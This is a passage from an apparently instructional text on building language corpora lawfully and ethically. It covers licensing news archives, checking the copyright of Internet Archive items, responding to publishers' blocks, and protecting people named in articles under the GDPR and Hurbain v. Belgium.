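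Libraries, too, may not own the copyright in the text they hold. The developers of GPT-NL accept text only from a provider that owns the copyright or has a licence from the owner. A copyright working group advising UKB (2026), the partnership of Dutch university libraries, pointed out that universities do not own the copyright in the scholarly publications in their repositories.

### Making the request

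The GPT-NL agreement is a useful model because a public research organisation, TNO, negotiated it with commercial publishers. NDP Nieuwsmedia, the publishers' trade association, brought in archives from more than 30 news titles. With ANP also taking part, the project gained over 20 billion text tokens. According to Computable, a Dutch technology news site, the project and the data provider first set the licence terms, then meet to discuss them and sign a contract. The provider receives a link for transferring the files only after signing. The invented team already has its files but has no contract.

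A team approaching a small news site can write to its owner or managing director. A request to a national newspaper should go to the licensing department, with a copy to the editor. If the team wants text from many titles, going through a trade association may save it dozens of separate negotiations. In every case, the team should ask whether another company handles the rights.

The letter has to describe the project as the team expects it to be in five years, because the publisher will find out eventually. "Language research" is too vague if the team means to train a model that writes text, since a publisher can't raise concerns about training it hasn't been told about. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) reports that the publishers worried mainly about what would happen to their text once it was in a model. The developers responded with extra measures to stop anyone extracting licensed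 articles from it.

Researchers can easily forget to mention commercial reuse when they ask for permission. A university team may have no commercial plans, yet release its model under a licence that lets any company build a product on it. The permission letter should name the intended licence and explain what it permits. It should also distinguish between releasing the articles, a model trained on them, and only a description of them. For copyrighted text, TNO planned to publish metadata, such as information about what the dataset contains, but not the articles.

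The publisher also needs to know who will handle the files, including any partner that joins later. *Corpus Protocols* (Cayley, Gardner and colleagues, 2014) explains why publishers care about this. The project brought together the University of Nottingham, the British Library and the publisher Cengage Learning to work out how researchers could mine commercial text archives held by university libraries. Nottingham's library had access to many newspaper databases, including the *Times* Digital Archive, but the news data was not available for the project. The researchers instead used declassified US government documents, which Cengage had once sent the library on a hard drive as a backup.

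The team copied 673,060 files to the university network, where only project members could open them. Giving every member access took time, and the team could not build a web-based alternative before the project ended. These restrictions were reasonable from the publisher's point of view, because nobody can retrieve an unauthorised copy once it spreads. Publishers therefore want a secure network with monitored access and users they can identify. Cayley and colleagues report that the university shared its security policies with Cengage in confidence. Publishers are certain to ask how the files will be stored, so it helps to attach a storage plan to the first letter.

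The experience at Nottingham also shows that paying to read an archive does not necessarily give researchers the files. Corpus linguists often need the files to add grammatical labels to the text or compare one year with another, because a publisher's search page usually allows neither.

If a publisher hesitates, the team can ask for samples instead of full texts. Lancaster University's *Unit 9 Copyright*, from an older course on corpus linguistics, advises that publishers agree to samples more readily. It also recommends accepting a refusal and approaching someone else. But Bednarek, in *Copyrighted data*, considers it ideal to get permission to distribute complete articles under a public licence, partly because extracts limit the study of how a whole article works.

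### What to put in writing

Chiarcos describes a team that built a newspaper corpus and made it accessible without written permission, apparently after someone at the publishing house had agreed orally. Years later the people responsible there could not recall any agreement, perhaps because a reorganisation had changed who was in charge, and the publisher demanded a huge fee. Chiarcos tells this second-hand, names nobody and is unsure of some details, so the case does not show how common such disputes are. But any publisher can lose staff or reorganise, and an oral permission depends on the memory of the person who gave it.

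A written agreement should settle at least the following.

| Term | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Signatory | The signer's name and post, with confirmation that they can bind the publisher |
| Texts covered | Dates, sections and a file list; which freelance, agency and syndicated items it leaves out; the publisher's assurance that it can license the rest |
| Uses | Each intended use by name, including model training, and whether commercial use is allowed |
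| Redistribution | Who may receive the articles, the trained model and derived data such as word counts |
| Duration | When the licence ends and whether the team may keep a copy for checking its results |
| Credit | How to name the publisher and the writers |
| Withdrawal | How the publisher gives notice, what the team then deletes and what happens to models already trained |
| Payment | The amount and who receives it, or a statement that there is none |
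| Outputs | Who owns the annotations, translations and models that the team makes |

People may overlook how long their permission lasts until the project ends. In a second case that Chiarcos recounts, a different team asked the same publisher in advance and got explicit permission, but only for as long as the project ran. After that, it could neither share the corpus nor keep it. The team planned to release only the parts it had annotated, less than 15% of the original text, on the theory that German law would treat them like quotations in a scholarly paper. Chiarcos acknowledged that no court had confirmed this. Even if the theory holds, nobody can check the team's findings against the full corpus. A team whose permission will expire should at least try to negotiate keeping a sealed copy for verification.

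An agreement's withdrawal terms should promise only what the developers can do. TNO at first intended to let data providers leave GPT-NL whenever they liked. It gave this up because it could not retrain the model after every departure or make sure that every customer had switched to the latest version. A provider that leaves can now either have the developers take measures to keep its content out of the model's answers or continue to receive payment until a new version replaces the model. The developers are open about the fact that neither option removes the text from the existing model. The same rules apply to every licensed provider and are public, so a small publisher can see that it has not accepted worse terms than a large one.

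A dispute over who owns the outputs can ruin a project even when the parties agree on everything else, as the South African broadcaster's claim to researchers' translations showed. Cayley and colleagues left open whether the researcher or the publisher owns new results from text mining. They did assert that a publisher owns the copyright in the coded text of a 1785 newspaper, although the newspaper itself is out of copyright. The paper's first author worked for the publisher Cengage, and courts in some countries might well disagree. But a publisher that believes it owns this copyright can refuse to supply the files, so the agreement should also cover out-of-copyright newspapers.

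### Should researchers ask the journalists?

When an employer owns the text, its licence is enough in law. TNO quotes Rien van Beemen, the chair of NDP Nieuwsmedia, presenting the GPT-NL deal as proof that AI can develop "without using the work of our journalists without permission". The permission he meant came from the publishers. According to Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, the Dutch authors' union considers it unclear whether and how the journalists whose work is in the publishers' archives will share in any income.

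Journalists' unions want writers to have more say. Laura Davison, general secretary of Britain's National Union of Journalists, has called for opt-in mechanisms that let journalists decide how AI uses their work. The union and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for writers, surveyed 414 journalists. Waugh reports that 60% wanted AI companies to get a licence only with the journalist's explicit consent, and another 20% opposed licensing under any circumstances. In its letter, the NVJ reminds Dutch publishers that they have a legal duty to be transparent with freelancers. A research team can ask a publisher for the records it keeps to meet that duty.

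The survey is good evidence that many freelancers object to publishers licensing their work to AI companies without asking them. It is weaker evidence about staff reporters, who have a salary and knew that their employer would own their articles, and very weak evidence about attitudes to linguistic research. Someone who would refuse to let their articles be used to train a chatbot may not mind their use in a study of how headlines have changed since 1990.

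Requiring every writer's agreement would also exclude a lot of text, since former employees can be hard to trace. Wolters Kluwer compares GPT-NL, which has a permission-only policy, with Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers used the open web but removed text from sites that had opted out. Apertus did better on all four Dutch-language tests, despite being smaller. The models differ in other ways and the GPT-NL scores were provisional, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the permission policy. Still, the result suggests that requiring writers' permission as well as the news organisation's could weaken a general-purpose model.

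For private research on language, the publisher's licence and a notice to current staff seem sufficient. A generative model for public release needs more than this, because it may compete with the people whose writing it was trained on. The team should explain the plan to the newsroom, preferably through a union or staff representatives, and leave out the work of anyone who objects before training starts. Losing one reporter's articles will rarely harm a model. The team should collect the objections itself, since a reporter may not feel free to refuse an editor. Individual opt-outs make less sense in a study of the newspaper's own coverage, because the reporters with the most reason to withdraw might have written the articles that matter most.

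### The invented team's 40,000 articles

The hypothetical team has only informal approval from two staff members, so it should stop processing the files and restrict access to them. It should warn the two employees, who may have broken a company rule without realising it, before it writes to the managing director. It should then request a licence that covers both the files it already has and future use. If the director refuses, the team should delete the files.

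If the director agrees, the licence can cover the 34,000 employee articles once the team has removed any agency stories filed among them. The 6,000 freelance articles need sorting by contract. Suppose 3,500 came in under contracts that let the site license the text to others, 1,500 came in under contracts for publication only, and nobody can find contracts for the other 1,000. The director can license the 3,500 but not the 1,500. If the site is American, the missing contracts leave the publisher with only the limited default right from *Tasini*, so the team should treat those 1,000 articles as belonging to their writers.

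The site should forward the team's letter to the writers it can still reach, so that it doesn't have to give out their addresses. If 30 of them agree and they wrote 1,100 of the 2,500 unlicensed articles, the team leaves out 1,400, or 3.5% of the archive. Dropping all the freelance work would have been quicker, but it would have excluded 15% of the articles, or about 2.4 million words at the archive's average article length. It might also have removed most of the book reviews or foreign reporting, if the site relied on freelancers for them.

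The team can then replace "staff consented" in its paper with the checkable statement that the managing director licensed 37,500 articles for named uses on a given date, and that 30 freelance writers licensed another 1,100.

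## Taking text from the Internet Archive and other digital libraries

The hypothetical team took its other 36 million words from the Internet Archive, which Brewster Kahle founded in 1996. Nobody had to approve an export. Anyone can download most of what other people have uploaded, so a researcher can easily assume that everything on the site is free to use.

### What the Archive holds

Text reaches the Archive in several ways, and the copyright position depends on which.

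| Holding | How it arrives | Usual copyright position |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of old books | The Archive or a partner library scans a printed copy | Mostly public domain, at least in the United States |
| Users' uploads | Anyone with an account adds a file | Anything from the uploader's own novel to a pirated textbook |
| Books for lending | The Archive scans printed books that it or a partner library acquired | In copyright |
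| Saved web pages | Crawlers copy pages from the public web for the Wayback Machine | Mostly in copyright |

Copying a novel from 1890 takes nothing from its author, but copying a recent one from the lending collection may cost somebody a sale, and the author may have objected even to the lending. A saved news page belongs to a publisher that put it online for readers and may not know a copy exists. Uploads are the hardest to judge because two files that look alike on the site can have different histories.

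The Archive encourages bulk downloading where the rights are clear. In a blog post, the Internet Archive (2020) gave the command for downloading 166,000 public-domain books from the Library of Congress, about 60 terabytes. It added that many other collections have rights issues and "require agreements and conversation". A team working on English could start with the Library of Congress books. Teams working on smaller languages more often depend on users' uploads, so they have to do most of the checking themselves.

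### What users agree to

The Internet Archive's *Terms of Use* (2001) grant access "for scholarship and research purposes only". Users promise to obey copyright law, accept all the risk, and agree to cover the Archive's costs if their use leads to a claim against it. The Archive also asks researchers to list it in the bibliography of anything they publish.

The Internet Archive's original terms banned commercial use and prohibited copying any part of the collections offsite without written permission, which would have ruled out most corpora. The Internet Archive (2014) removed both conditions but still limited use to scholarship and research. Mark Graham, director of the Wayback Machine, pointed to that limit in an interview with Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, for Deck and Tameez's *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (2026).

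A university study of Victorian novels clearly fits the condition, and a commercial chatbot probably does not. A university that trains a model and then lets anyone build products on it falls in between, and the 2001 terms do not define research in a way that settles the matter. The university should write to the Internet Archive before it starts. The Archive's access policy provides for "tailored access" for researchers, so the request would not be unusual.

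Another of the 2001 conditions is harder to comply with. Users agree not to collect or store personal data about anyone, and the 2014 revision did not change this. Read literally, the condition would rule out nearly every news corpus, since news articles name people. The drafters may have been thinking of people who harvest names and email addresses, but a team with many saved news pages should ask the Archive rather than guess.

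According to its *Rights* page, the Internet Archive cannot guarantee the copyright status of any item or the accuracy of the rights information on an item's page, which usually comes from the uploader. Its 2014 terms let people rely on a Creative Commons label only "to the extent you trust the declaration and declarer", and note that the declarer is rarely the Archive. The Archive removes infringing material when it learns of it, so an item may be online only because nobody has complained yet, and it may be gone by the time another team tries to rebuild the corpus.

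### Books for lending and the Hachette case

For about a decade, the Archive and hundreds of other libraries practised "controlled digital lending", in which a library scans a printed book it owns and lends the scan to one reader at a time. In March 2020, after the pandemic closed schools and libraries, the Archive dropped the waiting lists and let any number of people borrow the same scan at once. Four large publishers, Hachette, HarperCollins, Wiley and Penguin Random House, sued the Archive that June.

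The publishers won in 2023, and on 4 September 2024 a federal appeal court in New York upheld the result. The judges accepted that the Archive was not acting commercially but rejected its fair-use defence because the scans served the same purpose as the publishers' ebooks and could replace them. The University of Strathclyde's *Internet Archive* guidance warns students that the Archive's copies of in-copyright books may infringe copyright. It links the liability to the emergency programme, but the appeal court's reasoning also covers ordinary lending to one reader at a time.

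Soon after the ruling, Kahle reported in *Author Archives*, his collected blog posts, that the Archive had removed more than 500,000 books from lending and would have to remove many more. Millions of scans remain available to people with print disabilities.

The court did not decide whether researchers may analyse in-copyright books by computer. Ten years earlier, it had held that scanning whole books to make them searchable was fair use, in a case against HathiTrust, a shared digital library run by universities. A corpus builder can still make a fair-use argument for private analysis, but the lending collection is a bad place to get the text. Its books have technical locks, and American law separately restricts breaking them. An exemption for text and data mining by university researchers covers only copies that the university owns or licenses without a time limit, so a borrowed scan does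 not qualify. A team also should not use a colleague's print-disability account to collect books, since the Archive gives that access for reading.

### Checking each item

A team can check a few hundred books by hand, but for a few hundred thousand it would have to automate most of the steps and check a sample.

1. Identify the work. Read the title page and the copyright page as well as the uploader's description, and note the author, edition, translator, publisher and year. One file can contain several works, such as an 1890 novel with an introduction from 1995 that is still in copyright.

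2. Record who uploaded the file and when. The Archive keeps both as provenance information, according to the Internet Archive's *Archive.org Information*. A library's scanning account is much better evidence than an anonymous username. Save a dated copy of the item's page, because uploaders can edit it.

3. Check the copyright in each country where the team will copy or release the text. In the United States, everything published before 1931 is now in the public domain. In the EU and the UK, copyright normally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so the books of an author who died in 1955 are free and those of one who died in 1960 are not. Project Gutenberg's *Terms of Use* show why this matters. The site is a well-known source of old books, but it gives no assurance about copyright outside the United States.

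4. Test any Creative Commons label by asking whether the person who applied it could have owned the copyright. Good evidence includes an account that clearly belongs to the author, a matching notice on the publisher's website, or a licence printed in the book. If there is none, the team can write to the uploader. The Archive does not give out contact details, but posting a review of an item automatically notifies the uploader's account.

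5. Keep the book if it is in the public domain or the owner has licensed it for the planned use. Ask if there is an owner to ask. Otherwise drop it.

The copyright status of some books will be unclear at first. HathiTrust's *Copyright & Access* page has a separate category for works whose status its staff could not determine, for example because the research is incomplete or the facts are ambiguous. A corpus team needs the same category in its spreadsheet so that nobody marks difficult books as public domain just to finish the job.

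### The 600 books

Suppose the invented team works in the United States. All 350 of the old books came out before 1931, so the team can keep them. But 40 of these books are still in copyright across the EU because their European authors died after 1955. The team can use those 40 in the United States but should leave them out of any version it offers to European colleagues.

Of the 150 books with a Creative Commons label, 60 pass the test because the author or publisher uploaded them or the book itself contains the licence. The other 90 were uploaded by people with no visible connection to them. The team posts a review on each of these, and 10 uploaders reply with evidence that they own the rights, so the team drops the remaining 80. Of the 70 books it keeps, 20 have noncommercial licences, and the team stores those separately in case it later wants to let companies use the corpus.

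Of the 100 books without rights information, 35 were published before 1931, and the uploaders had simply left the rights field blank. The team finds owners for 40 of the others, and 15 of those owners agree. It cannot trace an owner for the last 25.

This leaves 470 books. At an average of 60,000 words each, the 130 missing books contained 7.8 million words, a little over a fifth of the total. Nearly all of them are recent, so the corpus now contains a higher proportion of old-fashioned language, which may matter more than the lost volume. The team could buy printed copies of the most useful missing books and scan them for private analysis. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* accepted that scanning purchased books was fair use, so an American team is in a much better position if it buys a copy than if it takes an unexplained upload.

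### Saved news pages

News sites delete articles, redesign their archives and go out of business. A Pew Research Center study, cited in the Internet Archive's *FAQ publishers blocking the Wayback Machine*, found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Deck and Tameez quote B.J. Mendelson, a newsletter editor who covers an area of New York State with little local news and depends on saved articles from newspapers that no longer exist.

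Archived news can also fill gaps in other datasets. GDELT, a project that monitors news from around the world, publishes the Global Knowledge Graph, which records the people, organisations, places and themes in each article, along with the article's web address. *ReGKG-2025* (2026) reconstructs the part of the graph missing for 14 June to 2 July 2025, and cites the Wayback Machine's index and Common Crawl's news collection. Names and themes are a poor substitute for the articles, so publishing them does the publisher much less commercial harm than publishing the articles would, although it may matter a good deal to the people named.

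Saving a page does not change who owns it. The Library of Congress opens its own web archive for education and research. It has permission for many of the sites, relies on fair use for others, and waits a year before making a saved page available, but it tells users that they must decide for themselves whether their use is legal and get written permission to redistribute material still in copyright.

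A team using archived news articles still has to check the live site's robots.txt file and terms for objections added since the articles were saved. If the site has closed, the latest archived versions of the file and terms are the best guide. The team should also find out why an article is missing from the live site before restoring it from an archive. The publisher may have lost it in a redesign, or may have withdrawn it because it was wrong, a court ordered its removal, or someone named in it asked for it to be taken down.

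### The publishers' blocks

Since 2025, many publishers have tried to keep their articles out of the Wayback Machine. For a January 2026 article, Deck and Tameez examined the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 refused at least one crawler that they associated with the Internet Archive. By May, their count had risen to 382 sites, of which 342 were local and 93% were in the United States. A few owners account for much of the blocking. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes the January article as attributing 87% of the 241 sites to one company, USA Today Co., though the May article puts the company's share at about 80%.

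heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports this as a rise of more than 50% in blocking. The arithmetic is correct, but Deck and Tameez looked in more places the second time. They added sites that were not in the original list and included more crawlers, so some of the 141 additional sites may have been blocking the Archive in January too. Some publishers may also be blocking the wrong crawler. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), 23 major news sites refuse one called "ia_archiverbot", which Graham says the Wayback Machine does not use.

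Publishers object that AI companies can use archive copies to get round a publisher's refusal. A newspaper can tell AI companies' crawlers to stay off its own site, but its instructions do not apply to the copies of its articles on the Archive's site. The *New York Times* complained in a statement to Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine gives AI companies and others "unfettered access" to its articles without authorisation. Robert Hahn, who handles licensing at *The Guardian*, was more sympathetic. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Archive "tends to be good citizens" and that other people abuse its well-intentioned work.

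In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Graham replies that the publishers' concerns are understandable but "unfounded", because the Archive built the Wayback Machine for human readers and uses rate limits, filters and monitoring to stop large-scale extraction. He thinks blocking the Archive will damage the public record and do little about AI. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* summarises a related point, that any leak would happen when a company takes pages out of the Archive, a step the Archive can control, and not when the Archive saves them.

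The publishers' fear that AI companies take their articles from the Wayback Machine is better described as unproven than unfounded. No publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that this had happened, but that gives the Archive limited support, because the Archive holds the logs and publishers cannot see who downloads pages from its site. Kahle himself describes somebody using dozens of rented computers to pull text from the Archive's scanned books, fast enough to crash the site. Those books were in the public domain, so the incident is not evidence that anyone took newspaper articles, but it does show that the Archive's controls have failed at least once.

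*The Guardian* has found a better compromise than a complete block. It lets the Internet Archive's crawler save its pages but keeps its articles out of the Archive's API and the Wayback Machine's public pages. Historians may be able to consult the saved copies one day, whereas there may be nothing to consult if a publisher blocks the crawler. Researchers today would still have to ask *The Guardian* for the articles.

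A team that takes blocked articles from the Wayback Machine to train a generative model would be doing what the publishers fear, even if the team is at a university. It should treat the block as a refusal and ask the publisher for permission. The block is much weaker evidence that a publisher would object to a private study of how local papers reported elections. Such a study could reasonably use pages saved before the block, if a copyright exception covers the copying and the publisher has not separately prohibited research.

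Existing snapshots can also become inaccessible. Techdirt reports that people who look up the *Des Moines Register* in the Wayback Machine now get a message that the address "has been excluded". A team that relies on saved pages should therefore keep a private, dated list of the addresses it used, or it may later be unable to show where its text came from.

### The load on the library

Kahle reports that on a holiday weekend in May 2023, 64 virtual machines rented from Amazon's cloud service sent the Internet Archive tens of thousands of requests per second for the text files of public-domain books, which took the site down for all users for about an hour. Engineers blocked the machines, but a couple of hours later another 64 started doing the same thing, and the site went down for about another hour.

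Copyright law did not prevent anyone from copying those books, but the copying harmed the Archive's staff and everyone else who wanted to use the library that afternoon. *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) describes the same pressure on the free encyclopedias, software directories and scientific repositories that volunteers, librarians and researchers have built over thirty years, now that AI developers want their contents. Some libraries respond by blocking automated programs entirely. Project Gutenberg, for example, reserves its website for human users and blocks addresses that appear to use automated tools.

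Kahle's requests to bulk users are modest. He asks them to start slowly and increase the rate gradually, to email the Archive before a large project, and to contact it if it blocks them instead of starting again from other IP addresses.

Choosing the right files helps even more. The Library of Congress collection averages about 360 megabytes per book, most of it presumably page images. At that size, the invented team's 600 books would take up roughly 217 gigabytes, whereas 36 million words of plain English text take up about 0.2 gigabytes. If the Archive's own text files are good enough, the team can reduce the load about a thousandfold by not downloading the images. Teams working on languages that the Archive's software recognises poorly will still need the images, so they have the most reason to write to the Archive before they start.

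A team with a grant can also donate towards the Internet Archive's costs. The Archive charges nothing for uploads or storage, but estimates that keeping a gigabyte permanently costs it about $2. A donation buys no rights in the text, and the team should not describe it as payment for a licence.

### Routes agreed with a library

Several libraries now offer researchers text on agreed terms, which can spare them much of the checking.

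HathiTrust is the most cautious. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits downloading books in bulk with automated tools, except through the datasets HathiTrust provides, and what a person can read depends on the country they are in. For books still in copyright, HathiTrust offers what it calls non-consumptive research, in which researchers run their programs on the text inside a secure computing environment and take away results such as word frequencies, but not the books. This works well for studying when a word came into use but poorly for training a language model, because the model may be able to reproduce passages from the books and so is much harder to release than a table of counts.

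The Internet Archive has a comparable service for saved web pages, called ARCH. It supplies datasets made from web-archive collections, including lists of the people, places and organisations named in the pages and maps of the links between sites. Researchers who only need that kind of data can avoid copying the pages.

Other libraries supply complete texts, but only those in the public domain. The Dutch national library has supplied public-domain text for GPT-NL. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) worked on *Institutional Books 1.0* with Harvard's library, which had contributed more than a million volumes to Google's book-scanning project. The team identified 983,004 of them as public domain and released the text, about 242 billion tokens, with information about each volume. Researchers using the collection can see how the team decided on a book's copyright status, which uploaders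 on the Internet Archive rarely explain.

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues, 2025) is larger, at about two trillion tokens, and combines public-domain text with openly licensed material from many sources. Using it saves a team from negotiating with each library, but the team then depends on the compilers' judgement about rights, which in turn depends on labels that other people applied. Before relying on any such collection, it would be sensible to check a random sample of items against their original sources.

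Getting text by agreement with a library is usually better when the library has it. A library that can supply some of the invented team's 350 old books would probably provide cleaner files, more reliable dates and a person to contact about errors. However, libraries have scanned far more in some languages than in others, and a team working on Maithili or Fongbe may find that the only copy of a book is one that an enthusiast scanned at home. The team should not reject the upload merely because it came from an individual, since the uploader's lack of rights makes no difference if the book is old enough to be out of copyright.

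### Is public-domain text free to use?

Once the copyright in a text has expired, researchers don't need permission to use it, and nobody can demand a fee. The law deliberately gives authors and their heirs control for only a limited time, after which everyone can build on the work. If research teams felt obliged to trace the descendants of every Victorian novelist, they would be restoring a right that the law meant to end, and most of the corpora that small languages need would never exist.

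Copyright never protected some of the people whose words and customs are recorded in old books. Missionaries and colonial officials published songs, ceremonies and family histories that they had written down from people who may not have agreed to publication and had no legal claim to stop it. The collector held the copyright, so its expiry did not settle the community's objection. HathiTrust recognises this in its policy, which allows it to restrict access to culturally sensitive material as well as legally protected material.

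A language model can reproduce a ceremonial song from such a book to people who never went looking for it, without the details of who recorded it and when that a reader would see in a library. This is a reason to take care with particular books, even though they have been on library shelves for a century and anyone can read the scans. It is not a reason to avoid old books in general.

Old text can also harm people through what a model learns from it. Books from before 1931 contain a lot of racism and contempt for women, often stated as fact. Filters designed for modern web pages tend to work badly on historical language and scanning errors, so Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, trained a classifier to find violent and discriminatory passages in public-domain text. Removing such passages makes sense for a chatbot but would ruin a corpus meant for studying how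 attitudes have changed, so a team serving both purposes should label them and let users decide whether to remove them.

The hypothetical team now has 385 public-domain books, including the 35 it found among those without rights information. Suppose three of them are collections of ceremonial songs that a missionary recorded from a small Indigenous nation. The team can leave them out while it writes to the nation's council and waits for an answer. The three books contain about 180,000 words, half a percent of the original 36 million, so the team would be leaving out very little text.

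## Protecting the people named in the text

If the managing director and the 30 freelancers agree, the invented team will have licences for 38,600 articles. Many of these name people who had no say in the licences. In its draft paper, the team addresses these people's privacy only by stating that it followed privacy policies, which shows much less than it seems to.

### What a privacy policy covers

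The Irish Times' *Privacy Notice* (2025) is mostly about readers, subscribers, advertisers and job applicants. It explains how the company takes card payments, tracks which pages subscribers read, runs a wine club and films people near its Dublin office. These people can ask for a copy of their data or, with some exceptions, have it erased.

The last of nine sections covers people who appear in the journalism. The company warns them that their rights to erasure and objection may not apply, because European law exempts journalism from some data protection rules. Newsquest, a British newspaper publisher, likewise tells readers that its editorial material may contain extensive and sensitive personal data, and that the law exempts the press when it has a proper journalistic purpose. A subscriber who reads court reports may therefore have more control over their reading history than the defendants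 have over the reports.

A research team could follow such a policy fully and still copy the name of every crime victim in the archive without licensing any of the articles.

The same is true of the team's other source. The Internet Archive's *Access Policy* commits the library to protecting the privacy of "its users" and refers them to separate terms for using its collections. The Archive's privacy policy even treats researchers as people who need protection. *The service provides details about what kinds of personal information they collect* (PinkDev1, 2020), an entry on a website that reviews terms of service, quotes a passage about the name, address, telephone number and research proposal that the Archive may collect when a researcher registers.

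The Internet Archive claims on its help pages that it has a "legitimate interest" under European law in building collections and keeping them public. This justification applies to the Archive's work as a library, so a team that downloads the files needs its own. The Archive also lets users delete their account information, but this does not help someone whose divorce appears in a scanned newspaper.

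A news site's privacy policy matters if the export contains data about its users. The Irish Times promises to share readers' personal information only with third parties that help provide its services or work on its behalf. A site with a similar promise could break it by sending researchers comments with the commenters' email addresses. The invented team should check its files for account data and delete any it finds.

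### What data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the personal data of living people, even when that data is already public. It therefore covers living people named in news articles, but not most of the people in the team's 385 public-domain books, who have died. It applies to organisations established in the EU and some outside it. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so an American team may have few legal duties to the people named in its articles, but a European partner that receives a copy will have many.

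A team covered by the GDPR needs a legal basis for using the data. Consent is one of six, but a team can't realistically get it from everyone named in a newspaper archive. Public universities usually rely on their task of doing research in the public interest. A private institute or company is more likely to rely on legitimate interests. It must then show that it has a genuine purpose, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

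The rules are stricter for data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sex life, all of which are common in news. Processing such data requires a specific exception. One exception covers facts that people have clearly made public themselves, such as a candidate's party, but not an illness that a reporter revealed. Another covers research, but only where EU or national law provides for it, so the team has to find the provision that applies in its country. Criminal convictions and accusations fall under a separate rule, which also requires legal authorisation, so court reports are among the hardest articles to justify using.

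The team must also tell people that it has their data, normally within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A news corpus is a good example of this exception, because writing to everyone named in the archive would mean finding their current addresses, and so collecting more personal data about many of them than the articles contain. The team must still protect their interests, for instance by publishing the information in a notice on the project's website, and preferably on the news site too. The notice can be short. The UK Cabinet Office's *Privacy Notice for Journalist Contact Details* (2019) sets out in a few lines which details its press office holds about journalists, why it holds them and on what legal basis.

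In return for some flexibility, researchers must put safeguards in place. They should hold no more personal data than they need, and if they can do the research without identifying anyone, they must do so. Researchers studying verb forms, for example, do not need the defendants' names. National law may relax some individual rights for research, and a team can refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the project.

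A newspaper's exemption from data protection law does not automatically cover researchers who collect its articles. The GDPR leaves each country to write its own exemption for journalism, and these exemptions generally depend on the purpose of the person using the data. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. *Apply the journalism exemption*, guidance from the British data protection regulator (the ICO), requires an organisation to reasonably believe that complying with the law would be incompatible with its journalistic purpose. A team training a language model has no such purpose. The ICO also lists academic work as a protected purpose, so the team may have an exemption of its own, but that exemption probably suits a historian writing about a political scandal better than a team releasing a training corpus.

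Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 resembles the GDPR but defines sensitive data more broadly, including marital status, property details and the names of a person's children, parents and spouse. An ordinary wedding report would contain several of these. The Act treats research as compatible with the purpose for which the data was first collected, provided researchers use the data only for research and do not publish it in identifiable form. A Nairobi university could rely on this to study a newspaper's archive with the names left in, but not to release the articles with those names.

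### An old article and a new harm

The leading European ruling on old news is the European Court of Human Rights' *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023). In November 1994, the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* published a report of about twenty lines on a series of fatal road accidents. It named a doctor, known in the case as G., who had caused one of the accidents under the influence of alcohol, killing two people. G. received a suspended prison sentence in 2000 and was legally rehabilitated in 2006. *Le Soir* put its archive online free of charge in 2008.

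A newspaper report that named G. became the first Google result for his name. In 2010, he asked the newspaper's owner to remove the report or take out his name, because he feared losing his patients or his job. The owner refused to remove it but asked Google to stop listing it, apparently without getting an answer. G. sued, and in 2013 a Belgian court ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the name with the letter X and pay one euro in damages. Hurbain argued that the order violated his freedom of expression.

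He lost in Strasbourg in July 2023, by twelve votes to five. Voorhoof (2023), in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber) : Hurbain v. Belgium*, notes that the Court had never before upheld an order to alter a lawfully published article in a news archive. The judges accepted that archives should, as a rule, stay complete and authentic. They then weighed seven factors:

- the nature of the information
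- the time since the events and the publication
- whether the information is still of interest
- how well known the person is, and their conduct since
- the harm from keeping the article online
- how easily people can find it
- the effect of the order on press freedom

G. was not well known, the article no longer had topical, historical or scientific interest, and free access to it had given him what the Court called a "virtual criminal record".

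The five dissenting judges thought that removing the article from search results would have been enough. Media Defence's *Judgment in Hurbain v Belgium right to be forgotten* summarises a similar argument put to the Court, that removing names from a news story alters the historical record, whereas delisting does not. This argument is strong for a newspaper's own archive but much weaker for a training corpus, since nobody consults a corpus to find out what *Le Soir* printed in 1994, and the original article still exists.

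The Court was not ruling on research, but a corpus with searchable names could cause the same kind of trouble that began for G. when the newspaper made the article easy to find, 14 years after publishing it. But Voorhoof reports that publishers have to weigh these interests only when the person concerned expressly asks, so the ruling gives little support for requiring a team to anonymise a whole archive in advance. He also explains that the Court treats a publisher and a search engine as using the data separately, and that a person can complain to either one first. By analogy, someone named in a corpus should be able to complain directly to the researchers.

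The case also shows how hard it is to remove a name from every copy. Hurbain's lawyer told the judges that *Le Soir* had taken G.'s name out of both its public archive and an internal "master archive". But the European Court of Human Rights records that G. and the Belgian government said the original version was still accessible in late 2021. An export from a news site's internal system could include names that the site has removed from its public pages. The invented team should therefore ask for a list of every article the site has corrected, anonymised or withdrawn, and make the same changes to its own copy.

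### Does publication justify later uses?

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that using public information can still violate someone's privacy. People expect facts about them to be shared in ways that suit the setting, though they rarely expect complete secrecy. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

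To judge a new use of information under Nissenbaum's theory, one asks who the information is about, what kind it is, who passes it on, who receives it, and on what conditions. A change that breaks the norms of the original setting counts as a violation unless there are good enough reasons for the new practice. One of her examples is court records. Anyone could already read them at the courthouse, but once governments put them online, an employer could read them without going there.

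Adding a court report to a corpus exposes the same facts to new readers under different conditions. A report printed twenty years ago reached readers in one town on a particular day, next to other news. Now any developer who downloads the corpus can read it, and a model trained on it may repeat an accusation to someone who asks about the defendant, without including the report's date.

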